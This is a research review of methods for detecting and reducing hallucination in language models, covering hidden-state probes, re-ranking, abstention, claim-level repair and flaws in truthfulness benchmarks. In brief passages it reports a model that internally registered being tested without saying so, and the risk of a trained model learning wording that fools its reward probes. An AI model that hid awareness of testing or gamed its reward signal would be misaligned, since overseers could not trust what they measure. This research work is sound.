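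A probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.65 does better than chance, but it can still choose a wrong answer most of the time when right answers are scarce. If one answer in ten is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, the probe would choose the right answer about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat voting by an average of 1.7 points, a somewhat better result than Xi and colleagues' probe achieved. It was trained on pairs of answers to the same question and read the answer itself, while Xi and colleagues' probe stopped just before the answer. The models and the number of samples also differed, so the two studies don't show which differences mattered.

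### Training the model to state the probe's confidence

Xi and colleagues concluded that their probe was more useful as a measure of confidence than as a selector. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a score of about 0.7 were right about 70% of the time. They measured this with expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

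ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *n* is the total number of answers. The probe's error was 0.014 on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and works that was not used to train it. The confidence expressed in Qwen's written output had an error of 0.529, because it was high even though most of the answers were wrong.

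Running a probe requires access to the model's hidden states for every question. One study avoided this by using the probe to create training data for the model.

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, reasoning aloud and ending with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. The probe scores each response, and a program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both at the end and wherever the reasoning mentions it.
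3. Another language model rejects responses whose wording no longer fits the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
4. The researchers fine-tune the base version of the model, from before its instruction training, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

When asked for the first British city to be European City of Culture, the model answered York with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the training example lowers the confidence to 66 but keeps York as the answer.

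On the three question sets not used for training, the average calibration error of Qwen's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with their original confidence reduced it only to 0.522, so the probe's scores account for nearly all the improvement. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 27.9%, but fine-tuning with the original confidence raised it to 28.1%. The small gain therefore came from retraining the base model, and the method doesn't correct answers.

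Assigning every response to a question the average of the probe's 20 scores as its confidence lowered the error further, to 0.099. We would expect this if most of the probe's information is about the question and little is about the particular answer.

The researchers also tried a more obvious label, the share of the 20 responses that were right. This share estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an error of 0.227. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's label more easily because it depends only on information in the hidden states. ConfTuner, a rival method that trains the final confidence figure directly, had a calibration error of 0.125. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the probe-trained model did (AUROC 0.815 against 0.783), so the choice between them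 depends on whether a system needs accurate percentages or a good ranking. However, when ConfTuner's model also stated a confidence in its reasoning, that figure differed from the final one by more than 20 points in 28% of cases.

All of these methods fail on firm misconceptions. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. Re-ranking can't correct these errors either, because the samples are likely to contain the same wrong answer.

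### What simple features can do

Samples often differ in ways that have little to do with knowledge. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, for example, Kirin had a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters answer logic puzzles four times each. Each puzzle asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. On the 39 test puzzles that got both right and wrong answers, a probe on the model's hidden states picked a right answer 34 times, compared with an average of 23 for random choice.

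A selector without access to the hidden states picked a right answer 35 times. It used only the answer's length, a ratio based on length, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it had reached the token limit. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one response never gave a readable answer, usually because it ran out of tokens. In 26 groups, avoiding such responses guaranteed a right pick.

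Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four readable answers. On the 32 test puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right answer 27 times, against 20.7 expected by chance. The simple visible features still picked one 24 times. The probe's lead of three puzzles is about nine percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 25, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden states helped beyond those features.

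A test on the first 48 tokens of the reasoning had a similar result. A probe scored the eventual right answer above a wrong answer to the same puzzle in 74% of 73 pairs, but a simple classifier given the same text did so in 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the conclusion usually came sooner in the wrong answer. When it did, the probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly, compared with only 52% otherwise, so it may have been detecting how early the conclusion appeared. On school mathematics problems, it ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.

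### Training on answers to the same question

If selection depends on comparing answers to the same question, a probe can be trained for exactly that. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, do so for mathematics. They sample 64 solutions to each training problem and minimise the following loss, averaged over every pair of a correct solution *i* and an incorrect solution *j* to the same problem:

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

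Here s_i and s_j are the scores of the two solutions. The loss is 0.13 when the correct solution scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a problem leaves it unchanged. Learning which problems are hard therefore does not reduce the probe's loss.

The scorer is a two-layer network with about two million parameters, which makes it larger than a linear probe but still small. It reads the hidden state at the end of each step in a solution. On GSM8K, the best version had a within-question AUROC of 0.724 for Qwen3-1.7B and chose a correct solution out of eight for 86.9% of problems. A network of similar size that read only the text reached 0.519 and 82.2%, but it was trained from scratch, so it is a weak test of what the text contains. A published text verifier with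 55 million parameters is a stronger test, and the hidden-state scorer matched or beat it in 15 of 16 combinations of Qwen model and dataset. A seven-billion-parameter verifier trained for mathematics did better on the harder problems but used roughly 100,000 times as much compute per solution.

The scorer still often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one among the samples. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, it picked a correct solution for 56.8% of problems, compared with 52.3% for the text verifier and 87.1% for the oracle. Li and Zhu don't list majority voting among their baselines, although majority voting beat Yuan and colleagues' probe on the same set of problems.

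For models that reason at length before answering, the scorer's ranking depends on which part of the text it uses. With Qwen3-4B, within-question AUROC was 0.672 when the scorer used the whole response and 0.884 when it used only the part after the reasoning. Li and Zhu suggest that hidden states during the reasoning may reflect mistakes that the model later corrects. Accuracy, however, rose only from 86.3% to 87.0%. Better ranking helps only on problems where the samples include both right and wrong solutions, and such problems may be rare for a strong model.

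### Combining the probe with a vote

Voting ignores how good each answer looks, and picking the highest score ignores how many samples agree. A weighted vote uses both. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives each candidate answer *a* the score

Score(a) = Σ p_i^τ, summed over all samples i that gave answer a

Here p_i is the probe's estimate that sample *i* is correct. With τ = 0, every vote counts equally, which is majority voting. As τ grows, the highest-scoring sample dominates, which is ordinary re-ranking.

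Suppose seven samples answer the question about the Boardwalk club. Four give The Smiths, each with a probe score of 0.3, two give Oasis, each with a score of 0.7, and one gives James, with a score of 0.8. Majority voting returns The Smiths, and choosing the highest-scoring sample returns James. With τ = 1, the totals are 1.2 for The Smiths, 1.4 for Oasis and 0.8 for James, so the weighted vote returns Oasis.

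In tests on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, this kind of vote beat plain majority voting on every benchmark. Xi and colleagues found a smaller advantage when votes were weighted by the confidence their retrained Qwen model stated. With 16 answers to each TriviaQA question, choosing the most confident answer was right 77.8% of the time, majority voting 78.6% and confidence-weighted voting 79.1%. The weighted vote was reliably better than choosing the most confident answer, but its lead over majority voting was within the margin of error.

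A weighted vote also makes rare right answers harder to select. In Orgad and colleagues' example, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. With τ = 1, Blaenavon wins only if its score is more than 29 times Caerleon's. With τ = 4, a score 2.4 times as high is enough, but a single wrong answer that the probe scores too highly can then outvote many right ones. A developer therefore has to choose τ on held-out questions.

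*Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) derives the τ = 1 rule for any score and tests it with scores from the model's output instead of a probe. The rule becomes ordinary re-ranking when nearly all the answers are different, because hardly any answer then has more than one vote. In the paper's experiments on mathematics, no score was best for every method. A score that works well for picking one answer may be a poor weight for votes, so a developer should test the score and the method together.

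Voting can be improved without using hidden states. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) train a small ranking model on five features describing how often an answer appears, how close it is in meaning to the other answers, and how consistent the reasoning behind it is. Across three datasets, this model was more accurate than plain voting with the same number of samples, and the gains were largest on question answering. A probe that is only slightly more accurate than plain voting might therefore be less accurate than this ranking model.

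### When re-ranking is worth its cost

Re-ranking can beat majority voting only where the samples include a right answer that is not the most common one. For Qwen on TriviaQA, this was about 11% of questions, which is the gap between voting and the oracle. On the 77% that voting got right, the probe could only match it or do worse. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measured such losses for a trained verifier. On GSM8K problems where most but not all samples were right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%.

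Before training a probe, a developer can sample answers to a few hundred labelled questions and compare the accuracy of voting with that of the oracle. If the two are close, a probe can add little. Otherwise, the developer can check whether the probe's within-question AUROC is higher than that of answer frequency. In Xi and colleagues' results, the probe's AUROC was lower on Natural Questions for both models, and voting and the probe were close almost everywhere else.

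Re-ranking with a probe is most useful when a system already generates several answers and can't easily count votes, for example because every answer is a differently worded paragraph. The main alternatives to a probe are then token probability and simple features such as length. Re-ranking is harder to justify if the extra answers have to be generated just for that purpose. Gekhman and colleagues gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding by sampling 1,000 answers to each question and re-ranking them, and voting on the same answers would have provided about a third of that gain.

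Stopping weak answers early could reduce the number of tokens generated, but the one direct test did not find a reduction. On 180 harder puzzles, Kirin compared two procedures. The first started six answers, used a probe to keep the best two after 80 tokens, and returned the better of those. The second finished three answers and let the same probe choose. The first was right on 45.6% of puzzles and the second on 40.6%, but with so few puzzles this difference is inconclusive. The first would also have generated more tokens (868 per puzzle, compared with 814). At least one of the six answers was right for 83% of the puzzles.

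Re-ranking always returns one of the sampled answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. On those questions, any selector returns a wrong answer, even if the probe scores it near zero. A system can avoid these errors only if it can decline to answer.

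## Abstaining and correcting claims in long answers

Using a probe to decide when to abstain is easier than using it to re-rank answers, because detecting hard questions can be enough. In the earlier example, the probe could not identify the one right answer to question B, but withholding all ten answers would remove nine wrong answers along with the right one.

The best cut-off depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so the system should answer only when

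p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses three points, the system should answer only when *p* is above 75%. This rule needs calibrated scores as well as a good ranking. The confidence that Xi and colleagues trained their models to output could serve the same purpose.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested abstention on SimpleQA by running a probe on every token that Llama-3.3-70B wrote. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and declined to answer. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who want answers that are both accurate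 and helpful.

### Training a model to decline

Instead of checking each answer, a developer can train the model to abstain. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, do this with a four-step method called CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning).

1. Ask the model each training question ten times. Label the question known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest.
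2. Record the hidden state *h* at the last token of each question, in one layer, and average the states of each group.
3. Set a target state *t* for each question, further from the other group:

   t = h + α(μ_unknown − μ_known) for unknown questions

   t = h + α(μ_known − μ_unknown) for known questions

4. Train part of that layer to produce the targets, by minimising the squared distance between its output and *t*. All other layers stay as they were.

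For example, suppose the known questions average 4 along one coordinate and the unknown ones average 2. With α = 1, an unknown question at 2.5 gets the target 0.5 and a known question at 3.6 gets the target 5.6, so the gap between them grows from 1.1 to 5.1.

ITI adds the same vector to every answer, but CASAL moves known and unknown questions in opposite directions, so the trained layer must learn to distinguish them. After training, the model runs without a probe or steering vector and needs no extra compute. In the researchers' tests, ordinary steering produced a similar hallucination rate but made answers to known questions less accurate.

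Yang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts. A model that refused every question would score zero, so they also report how often the tested model refuses known questions. The table shows their results on test questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying popularity.

| | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
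| Unknown questions attempted | 74.4% to 23.4% | 50.7% to 32.4% |
| Known questions refused | 18.2% to 19.1% | 7.9% to 11.7% |
| Accuracy on known questions | 91.1% to 84.3% | 95.8% to 90.1% |

After training, the model declined far more of the PopQA questions it did not know, but hardly any more of those it knew. The fall in accuracy is more serious than it looks. Before training, the refusal rate and the accuracy add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the known questions that the model attempted. If so, wrong answers rose from about 7 to 13 per 100 known questions on PopQA, and from about 4 to 9 on TriviaQA. The hallucination rate excludes these new errors because it covers only unknown questions.

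Standard fine-tuning methods achieved similar results, reducing the hallucination rate to 24–25% on PopQA and 33–35% on TriviaQA. CASAL's main advantage is efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It also used about 30 times less computation per token than a common lightweight form of fine-tuning.

The evidence that CASAL transfers to other data is less clear. After training on TriviaQA, the model attempted only 11.7% of the unknown questions in another dataset, EntityQA. But EntityQA's listed starting hallucination rate and accuracy are identical to TriviaQA's, which suggests a mix-up, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a model that answers questions about pictures of food, the hallucination rate fell from 72% to 33%, but refusals of known questions rose from 14% to 25%.

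CASAL uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers, so it is likely to work mainly for obscure subjects, as Cheang and colleagues' refusal training did.

### Predicting refusals and predicting errors

Hidden states can help predict whether a model will decline to answer, even when they add little to predictions of whether its answer would be correct. Kazei compared probes on hidden states with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and any year it mentioned. The probes were more accurate than the best of these classifiers at telling upcoming refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. But hidden states added at most 3 points when predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct, and on obscure questions the probe did 2.5 points worse than the classifier.

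Refusals are easier to predict because the last hidden state before the answer has to determine the first word, and Qwen's refusals nearly all began the same way. They also had little to do with what the model knew. All 147 were about events after its training data ended, while Qwen answered all 296 questions about earlier events and got 156 wrong. Strengthening its refusal signal might therefore make it more cautious about recent dates without making it better at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

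The 3-point limit does not apply to every small model. For Llama 3.2 3B, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of Llama's advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals. The larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests the cause may be Llama 3's post-training, in which Meta taught the model to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly. The two model families differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess.

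### Finding false claims as the model writes

Declining to answer is a poor option when a long answer is mostly right. Suppose an answer contains 50 true claims and no false ones, and a probe wrongly flags 10% of true claims. If these mistakes are independent, the answer has about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of avoiding a flag. Withholding every flagged answer would block nearly all long answers, so a system has to deal with each claim separately.

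Obeso and colleagues built their probe for this purpose. They wrote a large set of prompts, LongFact++, that ask for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published work. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to pick out names, dates, citations and similar details in the models' answers and check them by web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test on answers with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

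The probe gives every token a probability *p* of belonging to a false detail, and each detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens. This suits phrases such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The researchers trained the probe to minimise

(1 − ω) Σ_i w_i ℓ(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s ℓ(y_s, max p_i)

The first sum is over tokens *i*, the second is over details *s*, and the maximum is over the tokens in each detail. The label *y* is 1 for false and 0 otherwise, ℓ is a penalty for giving the label a low probability, and w_i gives tokens inside a detail ten times the weight of other tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and later focuses on the most revealing token in each detail.

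The researchers also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, an output baseline, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread.

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
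| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data did not include HealthBench's medical conversations or MATH's mathematics problems. The probes' lead was clearest on long answers. On TriviaQA, token entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.94 against 0.92). Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so developers still need to label long texts.

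A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of true details, the best probe found about 72% of the false ones in LongFact answers. In an answer with 15 false details and 50 true ones, it would find about 11 of the false details and wrongly flag five true ones. The method is also limited because it looks for false details, while many errors wrongly link real people, places or dates. The labelling process sometimes handled these errors by marking a whole phrase.

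Unlike a linear probe, the adapters can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this by penalising differences between the original and adapted models' next-token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, Llama-3.1-8B wrote almost as it did without the adapters, and the AUROC was still 0.89.

A probe on one model could also check text from another model, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better. Much of the signal is therefore not specific to the model that wrote the text, as Ashuach and colleagues found for short questions.

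Probes can also judge complete claims. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to divide each text into short, self-contained statements. A language model then reads each statement separately, and the probe uses that model's hidden state at the statement's last token. For example, the probe gave a 48% chance of being true to the false statement that the linguist Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. This method can catch a false link between two real names, but the system has to wait for a complete statement and run another model to extract it.

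Han and colleagues trained these probes on one set of topics and tested them on biographies. The AUROC rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.76 for a 405-billion-parameter one. The probes matched or beat methods that sample many answers, and used up to 100 times less computation. Discarding the lowest-scoring claims made the remaining ones more accurate for most models. For the smallest model, this worked better than discarding claims at random only when more than 70% of the claims were discarded.

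*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small neural network detects hallucinations at the token level better than a linear probe does. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) concludes that broad detectors based on hidden states do not carry over to new kinds of data.

### Teaching a model to repair its claims

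Flagging a claim warns the reader that it may be false but does not correct it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to revise flagged claims itself. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), was developed at the interpretability company Goodfire. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write text that earns a high reward, and in RLFR most of the reward comes from probes.

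To train the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 LongFact++ prompts four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted roughly five million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found 65% of them supported and 23% unsupported. The rest were undecided, including those where the two checks disagreed. The system uses four probes:

- The localization probe finds where each claim starts and ends.
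- The classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a proposed correction fixes the error.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a proposed retraction withdraws the right part of the claim.

When the classification probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the system shows the model its text and the flagged claim in a separate prompt. The model decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then writes a short continuation that does so. For example, in an answer about the Supreme Court case Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, the model described a raid on a logging operation. It then stopped to check the claim, wrote that no such raid had occurred, and explained that the case was about the government seizing company records.

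Before training, Gemma was much better at withdrawing claims than at correcting them. Its attempts to correct false claims succeeded only 15% of the time, while its attempts to retract them withdrew the right part 69% of the time. We would expect this if many of the errors came from missing knowledge.

During training, the reward for an intervention was its score from the correction or retraction probe, provided that the original Gemma rated the intervention readable and specific. Maintaining a flagged claim received no reward. Because retractions are easier to write than corrections, the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and aimed for six corrections to every four retractions.

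During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the new text, and the reward probes score the copy's hidden states. The model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, though it might still learn wording that misleads the probes. After training, the researchers used the reward probes to choose among 32 proposed interventions for each flagged claim. The chosen intervention resolved about 55% of the correctly flagged claims whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model, so a deployed system needs only one copy of the model.

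### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested RLFR on 999 new prompts about biographies, medicine, law and citations. In the main version, the system inserts each correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues writing from there. For every flagged claim, the model proposes 32 interventions. The system takes the most common choice between correcting, retracting and maintaining, then uses the probes to pick the best intervention of that kind. Hallucinations fell by 58% according to this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

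reduction = 1 − [G − C(F + R) + E(1 − S)] / G₀

An answer from the original model contains G₀ false claims on average, and one from the new system contains G. The probes catch C false claims, of which the model fixes a share F and properly retracts a share R. The probes also wrongly flag E true claims, of which the model leaves a share S unchanged.

The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer, and the new system made 9.6. The new system resolved 3.1 of its false claims but also altered or withdrew 0.9 true ones. Counting those 0.9 as errors gives a net figure of 7.4, which is 58% below 17.5.

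| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% (policy) |
| Interventions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% (in-context) |
| After counting repairs and damage | 7.4 | 12.5% (direct) |

Training alone accounts for the 10%. The in-context part comes from the model making fewer false claims after the inserted text. The direct part is the net effect of the repairs. The finished text still contains 9.6 false claims, some of them followed by a correction or retraction. The probes detect about 5.4 of these. The model corrects 1.2 of those, properly retracts 1.9 and mishandles the other 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding or withdrawing false claims, and little from recovering the right facts.

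Much of the benefit does not require the new training. When the researchers used the probes with the original Gemma and inserted interventions into its answers, hallucinations fell by 31%. The trained model had about the same reduction when the system graded its interventions but did not insert them. Goodfire's web article *Features as Rewards* attributes 24.9 of the original model's 31 points to the in-context effect. Inserting retractions at random places would show how much of this effect depends on finding the right claims and how much comes from reminding the model to be careful.

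Training and insertion together worked much better than either alone. With one proposed intervention per flagged claim, the reduction calculated from the published counts is about 57%, so generating 32 interventions per claim adds little once the model is trained. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled interventions gave a 39% reduction in a single run, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed something beyond copying examples.

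The probes were also better than Gemma at choosing among Gemma's own interventions. When the original model wrote 256 interventions for each flagged claim, using the probes to choose one resolved about 34% of the correctly flagged claims, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the interventions and 17% with a single intervention. The comparison favours the probes, because they had learned from hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had not been trained to grade.

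A model could also reduce its errors by saying less. Without insertions, the trained model made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6). With insertions, it made 59.1, or 7% fewer. This drop is too small to explain the result, since the number of claims not found false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Gemini could not settle some of those claims, so part of the increase may come from vaguer writing.

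The trained model almost never leaves a flagged claim unchanged, even when the claim is true, which affects about 0.9 true claims per answer. The original model left roughly 30–45% of such claims unchanged, but training did not reward this. Accuracy on MMLU also fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while scores on most other benchmarks barely changed.

In about 3% of answers, an intervention disrupted the rest of the text. In the Silverthorne answer, for example, the model later wrote that it knew of no such case, then kept discussing the case and withdrawing what it had just written.

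Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so any systematic mistake in its judgements could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand for such mistakes. Computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every intervention.

### Use in deployed models

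Obeso and colleagues judged their detector too unreliable for production, and RLFR is a research demonstration on a 12-billion-parameter open model. No frontier model developer appears to have announced using a truthfulness probe to withhold or rewrite factual answers.

Developers do read hidden states for other purposes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic translated Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states into text while auditing the model before release. The translations helped auditors diagnose safety problems and find cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors used the translations to assess the model, not to change its answers to users.

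## Measuring whether hallucination has fallen

A system can lower its hallucination rate by correcting answers, withholding them or saying less, and the rate alone does not show which of these happened. For short questions, an evaluator should count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. With a truthfulness method, it gets 55 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 25. Wrong answers have halved and precision (the share of attempted answers that are right) has risen from 60% to 73%, but users get five fewer right answers.

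Abstaining on 25 questions at random would also have removed ten wrong answers. A fairer comparison is to abstain on the 25 questions where the model's own confidence is lowest. The last row of this invented example shows a plausible result.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Truthfulness method | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73% |
| Random abstention | 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% |
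| Confidence threshold | 53 | 22 | 25 | 71% |

Against the threshold, the method's advantage is two answers, not twenty.

The totals also don't show whether the method corrected any answers. It may have withheld 20 wrong answers and five right ones, or it may have corrected ten wrong answers and withheld ten other wrong ones and 15 right ones. Both cases give the same totals, so only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish them. The method recovered knowledge only in the second case.

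### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. In the example, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, so the model would score lower on a leaderboard with the method than without it. Kalai and colleagues give a real case from OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

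The usual remedy is to subtract points for each wrong answer. With a penalty of c points, the original model in the example scores 60 − 40c and the method scores 55 − 20c, so the method scores higher whenever c is greater than 0.25.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this with a simple safeguard. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The study reports accuracy and the score with a one-point penalty. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which gives these approximate figures without and with the safeguard:

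| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% | 1% to 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% | 7% to 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% | 4% to 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% | 33% to 46% |

Wrong answers fell by about two-thirds in three models and by a third in Claude, but accuracy also fell in all four. The safeguard works without access to hidden states, so it is also a hard baseline to beat for any probe that makes a model abstain.

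Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can decide when a guess is worthwhile. With stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have scored by never answering.

### TruthfulQA as evidence

Many of the steering and decoding results come from TruthfulQA, which counts "No comment" as a true answer. Its scores for truth and informativeness can be combined to estimate how often a model is right, wrong or noncommittal. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions and wrong answers to 42%. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, so the other 37% were noncommittal or irrelevant. ITI raised Vicuna's share of true answers by 33 points but its combined score for truth and informativeness by only 22.5, which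 suggests that about a third of the gain came from uninformative answers.

Sun found a clear case where caution could be mistaken for accuracy when testing contrastive decoding, which scores tokens by the difference between two sets of predictions. As the method's strength rose from 0.1 to 2, the share of true answers stayed between 84% and 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%.

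*Gaming TruthfulQA*, by Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025), describes a different problem with the multiple-choice version. Many items can be solved without reading the question. One asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, and two of its four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only right answer. Another trick is to pick the option that differs most from the rest. A decision tree combining both tricks could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy, and a working version reached about two-thirds.

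TruthfulQA's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that their original scoring computed the probability of each answer separately. A model scored this way never sees the options together, so it can't pick the right answer by looking for the odd one out. Li and colleagues' multiple-choice results for ITI use this kind of scoring, so that objection doesn't apply to them. The creators also released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question.

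The new version still has clues in its wording. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the right answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reached 68.9% with a classifier that used six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the study's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is legitimate, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception, but it also lets a method raise its score by favouring denials.

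Wording matters even more when a truth direction is trained on TruthfulQA, as most are. Namjoo and colleagues built a test of 131 misconception questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answer is the longer, hedged one or opens with a negation. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on TruthfulQA chose the right answer 26.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned to prefer answers that look like TruthfulQA's true ones. A steering vector fitted on the same answers may likewise push a model towards denial and hedging.

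Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. Their procedure removes the pair that most strengthens the clues, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier performs close to chance. Training on this set raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed test to 45.0%. The procedure checks only six features, so a stronger classifier may still find clues in others. Chandak and colleagues found that clues remained in GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of a common-sense benchmark. Without the questions, their classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original benchmark.

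HaluEval has a cruder flaw. Its hallucinated answers to questions are much longer than its correct ones, averaging 11.2 words compared with 2.3, and Namjoo and colleagues' six features separate the two with an AUROC of 0.973. This makes wording an even more likely source of TRACE's gains on these questions.

TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them, and this exposure is hard to measure. A higher score could then reflect better recall of the benchmark rather than less hallucination. Lin and colleagues intended the questions only for models that had not seen examples from the set, and methods fitted on TruthfulQA do not meet that condition.

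Sun's evidence on whether overlap between training and test questions raises scores is mixed. A small network trained to adjust the model's logits raised the score by 7.5 points when its training data included 27% of the test questions, while a version trained on HaluEval instead lowered it by two points. However, the two runs also used different generation settings, and a narrower experiment found no benefit from overlap.

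### When the judge decides the result

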